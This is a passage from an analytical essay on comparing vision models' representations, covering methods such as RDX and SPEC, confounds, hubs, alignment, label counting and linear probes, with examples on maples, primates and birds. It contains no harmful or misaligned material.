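P and Q differ only in the positions of 3b and 5a. If the data set had contained just 3a, 5b, 0a and 0b, their distance matrices would have been identical and the difference would have been missed. A few odd items can also produce a group that doesn't represent anything in the wider population.

*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* measured how far similarities between models carry over from one data set to another. Ciernik, Muttenthaler and their co-authors calculated the linear CKA for all 2,016 pairs among 64 vision models on each of 23 image data sets. For each pair of data sets, they then correlated the 2,016 scores from one with those from the other.

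The average correlation between scores on different data sets was 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124, so two models that are more alike than two others on one data set are usually more alike on another. But the scores often changed, especially for pairs with medium similarity, and a correlation of 0.756 leaves over 40% of the variation in one set of scores unexplained by the other.

The training objective mattered more than architecture or model size. Similarities among self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, carried over best, and those between image–text models and models trained on labelled images carried over worst. The researchers suggest that labels and captions lead a model to learn features suited to particular categories, and that these features transfer poorly to images without those categories. They also mention that the layer they used may be further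 from the final task in self-supervised models.

The effects of objective and training data are hard to separate here, because only image–text models were trained on the largest data sets, and every model trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, used labels. The finding is useful for deciding which comparisons to repeat, but it is weaker evidence that the objective is the cause.

The results also depended on the type of image. Data sets of varied everyday objects gave similar results, but results from aircraft photos and medical images agreed poorly with almost all the others. A comparison on everyday photos is therefore weak evidence of how the same models handle images of tissue samples.

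These are overall scores, and groups may carry over less well because they depend on fewer items. A group is made up of particular items, so only its description can be tested on new ones. One way to do this is to split the items at random, find the groups in one half and write down what each seems to contain. Someone who hasn't seen the embeddings then picks the matching items from the other half. If the difference is real, those items should also lie closer together in the first model than in the second. If they don't, the group was an accident of the first half or the description was wrong.

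### Backgrounds and other confounds

A group can be stable across seeds and items and still have the wrong name. Suppose a set contains 100 photos of siamangs and 100 of other gibbons, and 80 of the siamangs but only 20 of the other gibbons are on grass. If a model groups photos purely by grass, a grid of nine photos from its grass group would contain about seven siamangs on average. A viewer could easily conclude that the model recognises siamangs.

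Kondapaneni and colleagues found this kind of pattern when they used RDX to compare DINOv2 with its predecessor, DINO, on photos of siamangs, gibbons and spider monkeys. One of the groups found only in DINO contained siamangs on grass. Others contained various primates behind fencing, distant animals among branches, and poor-quality images such as video stills. DINOv2 also had a siamang group, but with varied surroundings. They suggest that DINO is more sensitive to the background, a difference they could see because siamangs appeared in more than one setting.

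Their comparison of CLIP and CLIP-iNat on photos of crows and ravens is harder to interpret. CLIP-iNat is a version of CLIP trained further on wildlife photos from the iNaturalist platform. One group found only in CLIP-iNat contained large ravens on hillsides and beaches, and another contained crows around schools, fields and pavements. Species and setting go together in these groups, so the model might be using either. CLIP had a group for photos of footprints, even without a bird in them.

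To separate the two explanations, the comparison set needs unusual combinations, such as ravens in cities and crows on beaches. If a model groups the city ravens with the crows, it is grouping by setting, and if it groups them with the other ravens, it is grouping by species. SPEC and ReSi separate two properties in the same way, SPEC with photos made to include written labels and ReSi with random clues. If the data has no photos of ravens in cities, analyzing it cannot settle the question.

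Regression can also be used to correct overall scores. Gröger and colleagues cite 2022 work by Cui and colleagues that corrects RSA and CKA scores for similarities already present in the inputs. This could show, for instance, that two models agree partly because both respond to brightness. A person still has to check the groups, because the method only produces a corrected score.

### Hubs

A hub is an item that appears in the neighbour lists of very many other items. Each item appears in k lists on average, but the counts can be very uneven. In embeddings with many columns, items near the centre of the data tend to be fairly close to everything and often become hubs.

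The six digits have hubs at k = 3. In P, 5a is among the three nearest neighbours of all five other digits. In Q, 5a is in only three of these lists, and 3b is in all five. The scores of the 0s at k = 3 are misleading because the hub that fills the last place in their lists differs between P and Q.

RDX may be vulnerable to hubs because it averages the affinities from both directions, and the larger one dominates. Many items can have the hub as a close neighbour in one model even though most of them rank far down the hub's own list. If the same item isn't a hub in the other model, it can get high affinities with many items that have little to do with one another. RDX may then select it as the central image of a grid. The warning sign is a grid in which the outer images all resemble the centre but don't resemble each other.

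One easy check is to count how many lists each item appears in under each model, remove the items with the highest counts, and run the method again. Another option is to replace the average of the two affinities with the smaller one, so that a pair counts only if the change appears from both sides. A real group should still appear after either adjustment.

### Aligning the models before comparing them

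Two models may contain the same information but weight parts of it differently. Suppose c is 1 for a red leaf and 0 for a green one, and s is 1 for one species of maple and 0 for another. Model A represents each leaf as (3c, s), and model B as (c, 3s). Two red leaves of different species are 1 apart in A and 3 apart in B, while two leaves of the same species but different colours are 3 apart in A and 1 apart in B, so A groups by colour and B by species. But dividing A's first number by 3 and multiplying its second by 3 turns A into B exactly.

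Alignment means searching for such a transformation before the comparison. In RDX, this optional step learns a square matrix M that maximizes the linear CKA between AM and B. Kondapaneni and colleagues fit M on a random 70% of the items for 100 steps and keep the version with the highest CKA on the other 30%. SPEC-align also brings two models closer together, but by retraining one of them.

The clearest example comes from photos of four maple species. Without alignment, RDX found a group of autumn foliage photos that were close together in CLIP but not in CLIP-iNat. After the researchers aligned CLIP-iNat to CLIP, RDX no longer found this group. They conclude that both models can represent autumn foliage but that CLIP-iNat doesn't prioritize it.

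That reading is plausible, but the missing group doesn't prove it by itself. RDX returned five groups in both cases, so the foliage group could also have dropped out because other differences became stronger. Measuring the distances between the same foliage images before and after alignment would show which explanation is right.

Alignment can't restore information that a model has lost. If two images have identical embeddings, their embeddings stay identical after any transformation. Alignment also can't separate the 3s and 5s that are mixed in Q. Q has only one number per item, so M can only rescale or flip those numbers, which leaves every neighbour rank the same.

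#### Can several alignments be equally good?

Kondapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that two different alignments might reach the same CKA and lead to different but equally valid groups. This can't happen at the true maximum for the items used to fit M. Suppose two matrices had the same CKA to B but gave tables of dot products that differed even after being scaled to the same size. The sum of the scaled tables would have a higher CKA, and some other matrix M could produce it, so neither of the original two could have been the best.

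The objection still matters in practice because a fit of 100 steps may stop short of the maximum, at a point that depends on where it started. Also, if the embeddings have more columns than there are items in the fit, many matrices give the same result for those items but different results for the rest. A sensible precaution is to repeat the alignment with several random splits and keep only the groups that appear every time.

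Whether to align the models depends on the use. An image search that returns the nearest neighbours uses the original distances, so a difference in weighting changes its results. A linear classifier can learn its own weights, so the differences that remain after alignment are more relevant to it. Running the comparison with and without alignment shows which groups come from weighting.

### Which controls the published studies ran

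| Control | RDX | SPEC |
|---|---|---|
| Different training seeds | Not reported. All the digit networks used one seed | Not reported in the main text |
| Shuffled items | Not reported | Not reported in the main text |
| Other items | Several data sets, but no repeat of a comparison on new items of the same classes | Several data sets, but no test of whether a group returns |
| Confounds | Found by looking at the groups | Tested with written labels on photos |
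| Hubs | Not reported | Not reported in the main text |
| Alignment first | Yes, for the comparisons with unknown differences | No |

Besides running the k-means and cat tests described earlier, Jalali and colleagues checked SPEC by plotting the top 100 images from each of ten groups on two-dimensional maps of both embeddings. They also compared the distances within each group, which were smaller in the model where SPEC had found the group. None of these checks can show whether another training run or another set of photos would give the same groups.

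The missing seed control for RDX would have been easy to run on the digits, because the networks had two convolutional layers and trained for only five epochs (passes through the data). Ten runs of each would have taken little compute. Using one seed for all the networks kept the starting weights from adding differences, but it didn't show how strong the groups would be between two ordinary runs. Retraining DINO, DINOv2 and CLIP would take far more compute, but shuffling, splitting the items and counting hubs need only the embeddings that the researchers already had.

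## Deciding which model mixes classes, and whether it matters

RDX and SPEC find groups without using labels. To decide which model mixes classes, a researcher has to count the class labels in each group, in both directions of the comparison.

With the six digits, the groups found only in Q show that Q mixes classes, because each contains a 3 and a 5. The groups found only in P wouldn't be enough to show this. They show only that the two 3s are further apart in Q than in P, as are the two 5s, which could also happen if Q divided each digit into two styles without mixing different digits.

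### Reading the labels in a group

If nearly all the items in a group share a label, the model has probably learned a distinction that the other model draws less clearly. If the labels are mixed and the items have nothing else in common, the model probably confuses the classes. If the labels are mixed but the items share another trait, such as a season, a background or a pose, the model is sorting by that trait and may still be able to tell the classes apart.

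Pure groups are easy to misread because the method doesn't show which items the other model places near the group's members. A researcher can check this by looking up each member's nearest neighbours in the other model and counting their labels. For 3a and 3b, the nearest neighbour has the same label in P but a different one in Q, so Q has mixed them with another class. If their neighbours in Q also had the same label, Q would have split the class into finer groups and might be the more discriminating model.

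A group is more likely to look pure by chance when there are fewer classes. Nine photos drawn at random from four equally common classes include, on average, 3.9 from whichever class appears most, and seven or more come from one class in only about 1 in 186 draws. With two classes, the average is 5.7, and seven or more come from one class in 18% of draws. So seven ravens and two crows are weak evidence of a pure group, while seven silver maples in nine photos from a set of four tree species are fairly strong evidence. A grid also shows only the photos with the highest affinities, so it's better to count the labels in the whole cluster.

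#### Measuring mixing across a whole data set

Label counts can also describe a whole model. de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, sorted all the items into as many clusters as there are classes and calculated the mutual information between clusters and labels:

MI = H(label) − H(label | cluster).

H is entropy, the uncertainty in bits, so MI measures how much knowing the cluster reduces uncertainty about the label. The uncertainty about the six digits' labels is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. Each of P's three clusters contains only one label, so no uncertainty remains and MI is 1.58. In Q, four of the six digits are in clusters with two labels, which leaves one bit of uncertainty for each of those four. MI is therefore 1.58 − 4/6 = 0.92.

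de Paolis and colleagues applied this to 12 image networks and 5,640 photos of textures, with 120 photos in each of 47 classes such as "striped" and "woven". People had assigned the labels. The researchers represented each photo by the correlations between a network's features, which earlier work had used to generate realistic textures. Perfect clusters would give log₂ 47, or about 5.5 bits, but no network got beyond about 2.7. Later layers generally did better than earlier ones.

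They also compared each network's best result with its Brain-Score, a set of benchmarks for how well a network predicts brain activity and behaviour in object recognition. The correlation with the average score was −0.13, which is no evidence of a relationship. With only 12 networks, a correlation needs to be about 0.58 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a moderate one. Still, a good model of object recognition doesn't necessarily group textures as people do.

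### Maple trees in CLIP and CLIP-iNat

Kondapaneni and colleagues aligned the models before making the maple comparison. It is the clearest published case for counting labels because they give the species of every photo in all ten grids.

| Group found only in | Norway maple | Silver maple | Sugar maple | Red maple | Commonest species |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 of 9 |
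| CLIP, 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 of 9 |
| CLIP, 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 of 9 |
| CLIP, 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 7 | 7 of 9 |
| CLIP, 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 8 of 9 |
| CLIP-iNat, 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 of 9 |
| CLIP-iNat, 2 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 of 9 |
| CLIP-iNat, 3 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 7 of 9 |
| CLIP-iNat, 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 of 9 |
| CLIP-iNat, 5 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 of 9 |

The most common species in each group fills 43 of the 45 places across CLIP-iNat's five groups and 25 of 45 across CLIP's. If the four species were equally common, the total for five random groups would average about 19.

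CLIP's first three groups are as mixed as random draws. Counting the most common species in each gives 10 of their 27 photos, and chance would give about 12. The other two groups are mostly red maples, but CLIP may be grouping photos taken in early spring rather than recognising the species. The description of group 4 that the researchers obtained from ChatGPT-4o includes red spring buds and winged seeds on bare branches. Red and silver maples both flower before their leaves open, and the group contains seven red maples, two silver maples and neither of the other species.

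CLIP-iNat's group of sugar maples is the best evidence that it sorts by species, because the photos vary in season, background and lighting. Kondapaneni and colleagues put more emphasis on group 4, which consists of red maple leaves in autumn colours, and group 5, which mixes autumn and green silver maple leaves. They conclude that CLIP-iNat separates the two species even when both have autumn leaves, and suggest that CLIP may be sorting more by colour.

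Colour could explain part of CLIP-iNat's result too. Silver maples usually turn yellow in autumn, and ChatGPT-4o described the leaves in group 4 as bright red and those in group 5 as yellow and mottled. The green leaves in group 5 are therefore more informative than the autumn ones, because a model sorting only by colour would probably have put them in another group.

Kondapaneni and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how CLIP groups these 18 photos. In the preprint, they write that CLIP keeps the two groups separate but clusters each less tightly. On the project's website, they describe much more mixing in CLIP. Linear probes trained on either model classified both groups reasonably well, which fits the preprint better.

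CLIP-iNat's training included naming species, so it isn't surprising that its groups follow species. Its name in timm, a public library of image models, also lists two versions of ImageNet, so the iNaturalist photos may not account for the whole difference. The maple photos also came from iNaturalist. If some were already in CLIP-iNat's training data, the pure groups could partly reflect labels it was trained on.

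### Primates and mittens in DINO and DINOv2

In the primate photos, several of DINO's groups followed the background or the picture quality. DINOv2's groups mostly followed the animal. They contained siamangs in varied surroundings, tan gibbons, gibbons playing, white-cheeked gibbons and spider monkeys. DINOv2 put the photos of tan and white-cheeked gibbons in separate clusters, but DINO mixed them, even after alignment.

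Kondapaneni and colleagues take this as a sign that DINOv2 would be better at telling similar animals apart. That seems plausible, but the two groups may not be two species. In white-cheeked gibbons, adult males are black and adult females are tan, so some of the photos could show the two sexes of one species. A primatologist would probably notice this quickly, but anyone else could easily miss it.

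The researchers also list orangutans in the group of playing gibbons, although the data set has no orangutan class. Either some ImageNet photos are mislabelled or the description is wrong. Such oddities are worth checking in any comparison, because a mislabelled photo can make a sensible group look mixed.

A second comparison of the same models used photos of mittens, socks and Christmas stockings. DINOv2's groups were crocheted socks, crocheted mittens, children's mittens, horizontal mittens and vertical pairs of mittens. DINO had groups of children with Christmas decorations, Christmas items on their own and woollen clothes being worn. Judging by these descriptions, each DINOv2 group contains one type of object, while some of DINO's share a Christmas theme. DINOv2 also sorts the mittens by orientation, which is unrelated to the labels.

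### Crows and ravens

The crow and raven groups are much harder to interpret because CLIP-iNat's groups tend to combine a species with a setting. CLIP's groups include one for footprints and one for flocks of crows. Kondapaneni and colleagues chose this comparison because further training had not made the species easier to tell apart but might still have changed the groups.

Label counts can be misleading for the footprint photos, which have a species label but show tracks in the snow instead of a bird. If CLIP's group contains tracks of both species, a label count would record class mixing, even though grouping footprints together is reasonable. For a bird classifier, removing these photos from the comparison would make more sense than counting them as a fault in CLIP.

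### Letting a vision-language model name the groups

Describing groups takes time and concentration, so Kondapaneni and colleagues tried using ChatGPT-4o to describe the maples and the birds. They showed it a strip of five grids, listed the possible categories and asked for a short description of the consistent features in each grid. They found the answers clear, reasonable and helpful.

Some of ChatGPT-4o's answers conflict with the labels. It described the leaves in CLIP-iNat's fourth group as having smooth margins, but all nine photos show red maples, whose leaves have toothed edges. It reported fine teeth for CLIP's third group, though four of the nine trees are sugar maples, whose leaves have smooth edges between the points. Botanists use these features to identify maples, so someone who trusted the descriptions could form a wrong idea of what either model had learned.

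ChatGPT-4o's descriptions of the bird groups also conflict with the researchers' own. The researchers describe CLIP-iNat's fourth group as perched crows in urban settings and its fifth as flying crows. ChatGPT-4o described the fourth as birds flying in the sky and the fifth as birds with other wildlife, such as a bear or an eagle. Either one account is wrong, or the two number the groups differently.

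Von Klinski and Schall (2026) point out in *TaxonRL* that vision-language models struggle to distinguish species that look alike within the same genus or family. All four maples belong to one genus, and crows and ravens belong to another. *TaxonRL* aims to reduce this problem with training that rewards correct intermediate steps in the classification. Newer models may also do better than ChatGPT-4o, but a fluent description will still need checking.

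Another problem is that the prompt asks for consistent features, which assumes that each grid has some. CLIP's first two maple groups are as mixed as random draws, yet ChatGPT-4o described their leaf shapes in detail. A simple control is to include grids of randomly chosen photos without telling it. If ChatGPT-4o describes those just as confidently, its descriptions are not evidence that a group has a common feature.

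The prompt presents five groups from one direction. It would also help to include the photos that the other model places near each group's members, so that the model could describe how the group differs from those photos instead of describing its theme. A person can then test the description on new photos, as with the split data set in the previous section.

### When a difference in grouping changes the answers

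Whether a difference matters depends on how the embeddings are used. In the earlier leaf example, model A represents a leaf as (3c, s) and model B as (c, 3s), where c is the colour and s the species, each either 0 or 1. Suppose there is one leaf for each of the four combinations. In A, every leaf's nearest neighbour has the same colour but the other species, so a program that predicts a leaf's species by copying its nearest neighbour's is always wrong. In B, the nearest neighbour has the same species, so the program is always right. A linear classifier gets every leaf's species right in both models, because it can give c zero weight.

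A and B can also produce identical outputs from these two representations. If A multiplies its second number by 1 and B multiplies its by 1/3, both output s exactly. Conversely, two networks with A's representation can give different answers if one outputs the species and the other the colour.

Braun (2025) studied how representation relates to function in two-layer linear networks, which are simple enough to analyse completely, and in simulations of nonlinear ones. Networks could have similar representations without similar functions, and the reverse. Robustness to noise in the network's own weights tied the representation to the task, but robustness to input noise and the size of the generalization error did not.

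The leaf example illustrates a possible reason. A's output gives the colour number a weight of 0, but if noise changes that weight to 0.1, the output for every red leaf shifts by 0.3. A network that has to withstand such noise is better off shrinking the colour number, since the task doesn't need it. For such networks, differences in grouping may reveal more about what they do.

There is no general rule for ordinary networks. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (2024) sets out the requirement that differences in behaviour correspond to differences in representational similarity, and treats which measures meet it as an open question. The practical answer is to measure behaviour separately.

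#### What the linear probes found

Kondapaneni and colleagues trained linear probes on the models in four of their comparisons:

| Photos | Original model | Newer or further-trained model | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mittens, socks and stockings | DINO, 93.3% | DINOv2, 96.5% | +3.2 |
| Primates | DINO, 91.8% | DINOv2, 92.1% | +0.3 |
| Maples | CLIP, 75.2% | CLIP-iNat, 79.6% | +4.4 |
| Crows and ravens | CLIP, 79.0% | CLIP-iNat, 78.7% | −0.3 |

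RDX found groups in all four comparisons, but accuracy changed noticeably in only two. If the researchers scored each probe on 1,500 photos, each accuracy would have a standard error of up to about one point, so the changes for primates and birds would be too small to distinguish from zero.

The primate probes had to choose between gibbon, siamang and spider monkey. Tan and white-cheeked gibbons both count as gibbons, so separating them doesn't help on this test, and the result doesn't show that DINOv2's groups are useless. A probe trained on labels for the different gibbons could show whether DINOv2 makes them easier to tell apart.

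Similar accuracy doesn't mean two models make the same mistakes, either. The two probes misclassified about 21.0% and 21.3% of the bird photos. If their mistakes were on entirely different photos, they would disagree on about 42% of the set. Comparing their answers photo by photo, as the researchers did for the digits 3, 5 and 8, would show how often they disagree.

#### Inside the maple groups

Kondapaneni and colleagues looked at the probes' answers for maples within CLIP-iNat's groups. In the group of nine sugar maples, the CLIP-iNat probe got seven right and the CLIP probe got five. In group 3, which shows young, bushy trees around rocks and water, they got eight and four right, respectively. Both probes did reasonably well on the two groups with autumn leaves, and the researchers conclude that this difference may not matter for classification.

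They suggest that CLIP-iNat has learned to associate the scene in group 3 with silver maples. Silver maples often grow on riverbanks, so the scene would be a useful clue. But if the probe had labelled every tree in the group a silver maple, it would have got seven right. It got eight, so it must have labelled at least one of the two other trees correctly, which means it can't be using the scene alone.

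These are small numbers, and the researchers discuss the two groups because the answers differed there. A larger set of new photos matching each description would be a better test. If the groups explain the 4.4-point gap, the gap should be wider for sugar maples in varied seasons and young trees by the water than for the other photos. Kondapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that only some of the groups correspond to differences in classification, and that linking groups to performance needs more work. They propose adding information from a classifier to RDX, which could direct the search towards groups that affect the classifier's answers.

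Low neighbourhood overlap can also help identify images that models are likely to misclassify, but Ma and colleagues' results showed that the link is loose.

### Training a student on the pairs it wrongly merges

If differences in grouping cause mistakes, correcting those differences should make a model more accurate. Mugisha and Irakiza tested a similar idea with Representational Difference Distillation, their RDX-based method for training a student network from a teacher.

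Every 20 epochs, the method compares how the two networks rank the training images. For each image, it picks another that is most distinctly close to it in the teacher but not in the student. Training then pulls the student's embedding of the original image towards the teacher's embedding of the chosen one. The method also finds the 1,024 images that are most distinctly close to the original in the student but not in the teacher, and training pushes the student's embedding away from images drawn at random from this pool. Images on which the two networks disagree more get more weight.

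These are the test accuracies on CIFAR-100, where the teacher reaches 79.42%:

| Training method | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Matching the teacher's outputs | 72.93% |
| Matching distances and angles between images | 71.55% |
| Contrasting with randomly drawn images | 75.45% |
| Representational Difference Distillation | 75.58% |
| Matching outputs, starting with the images that show least disagreement | 72.96% |
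| Matching outputs, using only the 15% with least disagreement | 59.49% |

The lead of RDX over random contrasts is 13 of the 10,000 test images, from one run each, which is within the usual variation between seeds. Its lead over matching outputs is 2.65 points, but random contrasts achieve 2.52 of those points without RDX. These results don't demonstrate a gain from knowing where the two networks disagree.

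The last two rows show that choosing training images by their disagreement didn't help either. The last row's very low score is hard to interpret because a student trained on any 15% of the images would probably do badly, and the paper has no run on a random 15% for comparison.

The method might also be correcting the wrong pairs. It treats a pair as wrongly merged when the student places two images closer together than the teacher does, whatever their labels. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so up to 499 of the 1,024 images in a pool could belong to the same class as the image they are contrasted with. Pushing those away would separate images that belong together. Training already uses the labels, so the pool could easily be limited to images from other classes. That would test the narrower question of whether correcting class mixing helps, rather than correcting every disagreement.

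The experiment covers one teacher, one student and one data set, and Mugisha and Irakiza didn't test the parts of their method separately. The choice of images to pull closer, the choice of images to push away and the weighting could have effects that cancel out. SPEC-align did improve CLIP's accuracy, subject to the doubts about its training data described earlier.

### Whether the groups help people

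No one appears to have published a study in which people outside the research team used RDX or SPEC groups to make a decision about a model. Kondapaneni and colleagues cite earlier work in which explanations of a single model helped people understand it, and they propose testing RDX next with experts such as radiologists and ecologists. The closest evidence is the user test of the Embedding Comparator, which counted people's insights without checking them.

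A study could avoid that problem by asking for predictions. Some participants would see the groups from both directions, and others would see random grids from the same photos. Everyone would then predict which model classifies each of several new photos correctly. If the groups are useful, the people who saw them should predict better. The maples would suit such a study because an ecologist could work out from the pictures in the groups that CLIP-iNat should do better than CLIP on sugar maples photographed in different seasons.
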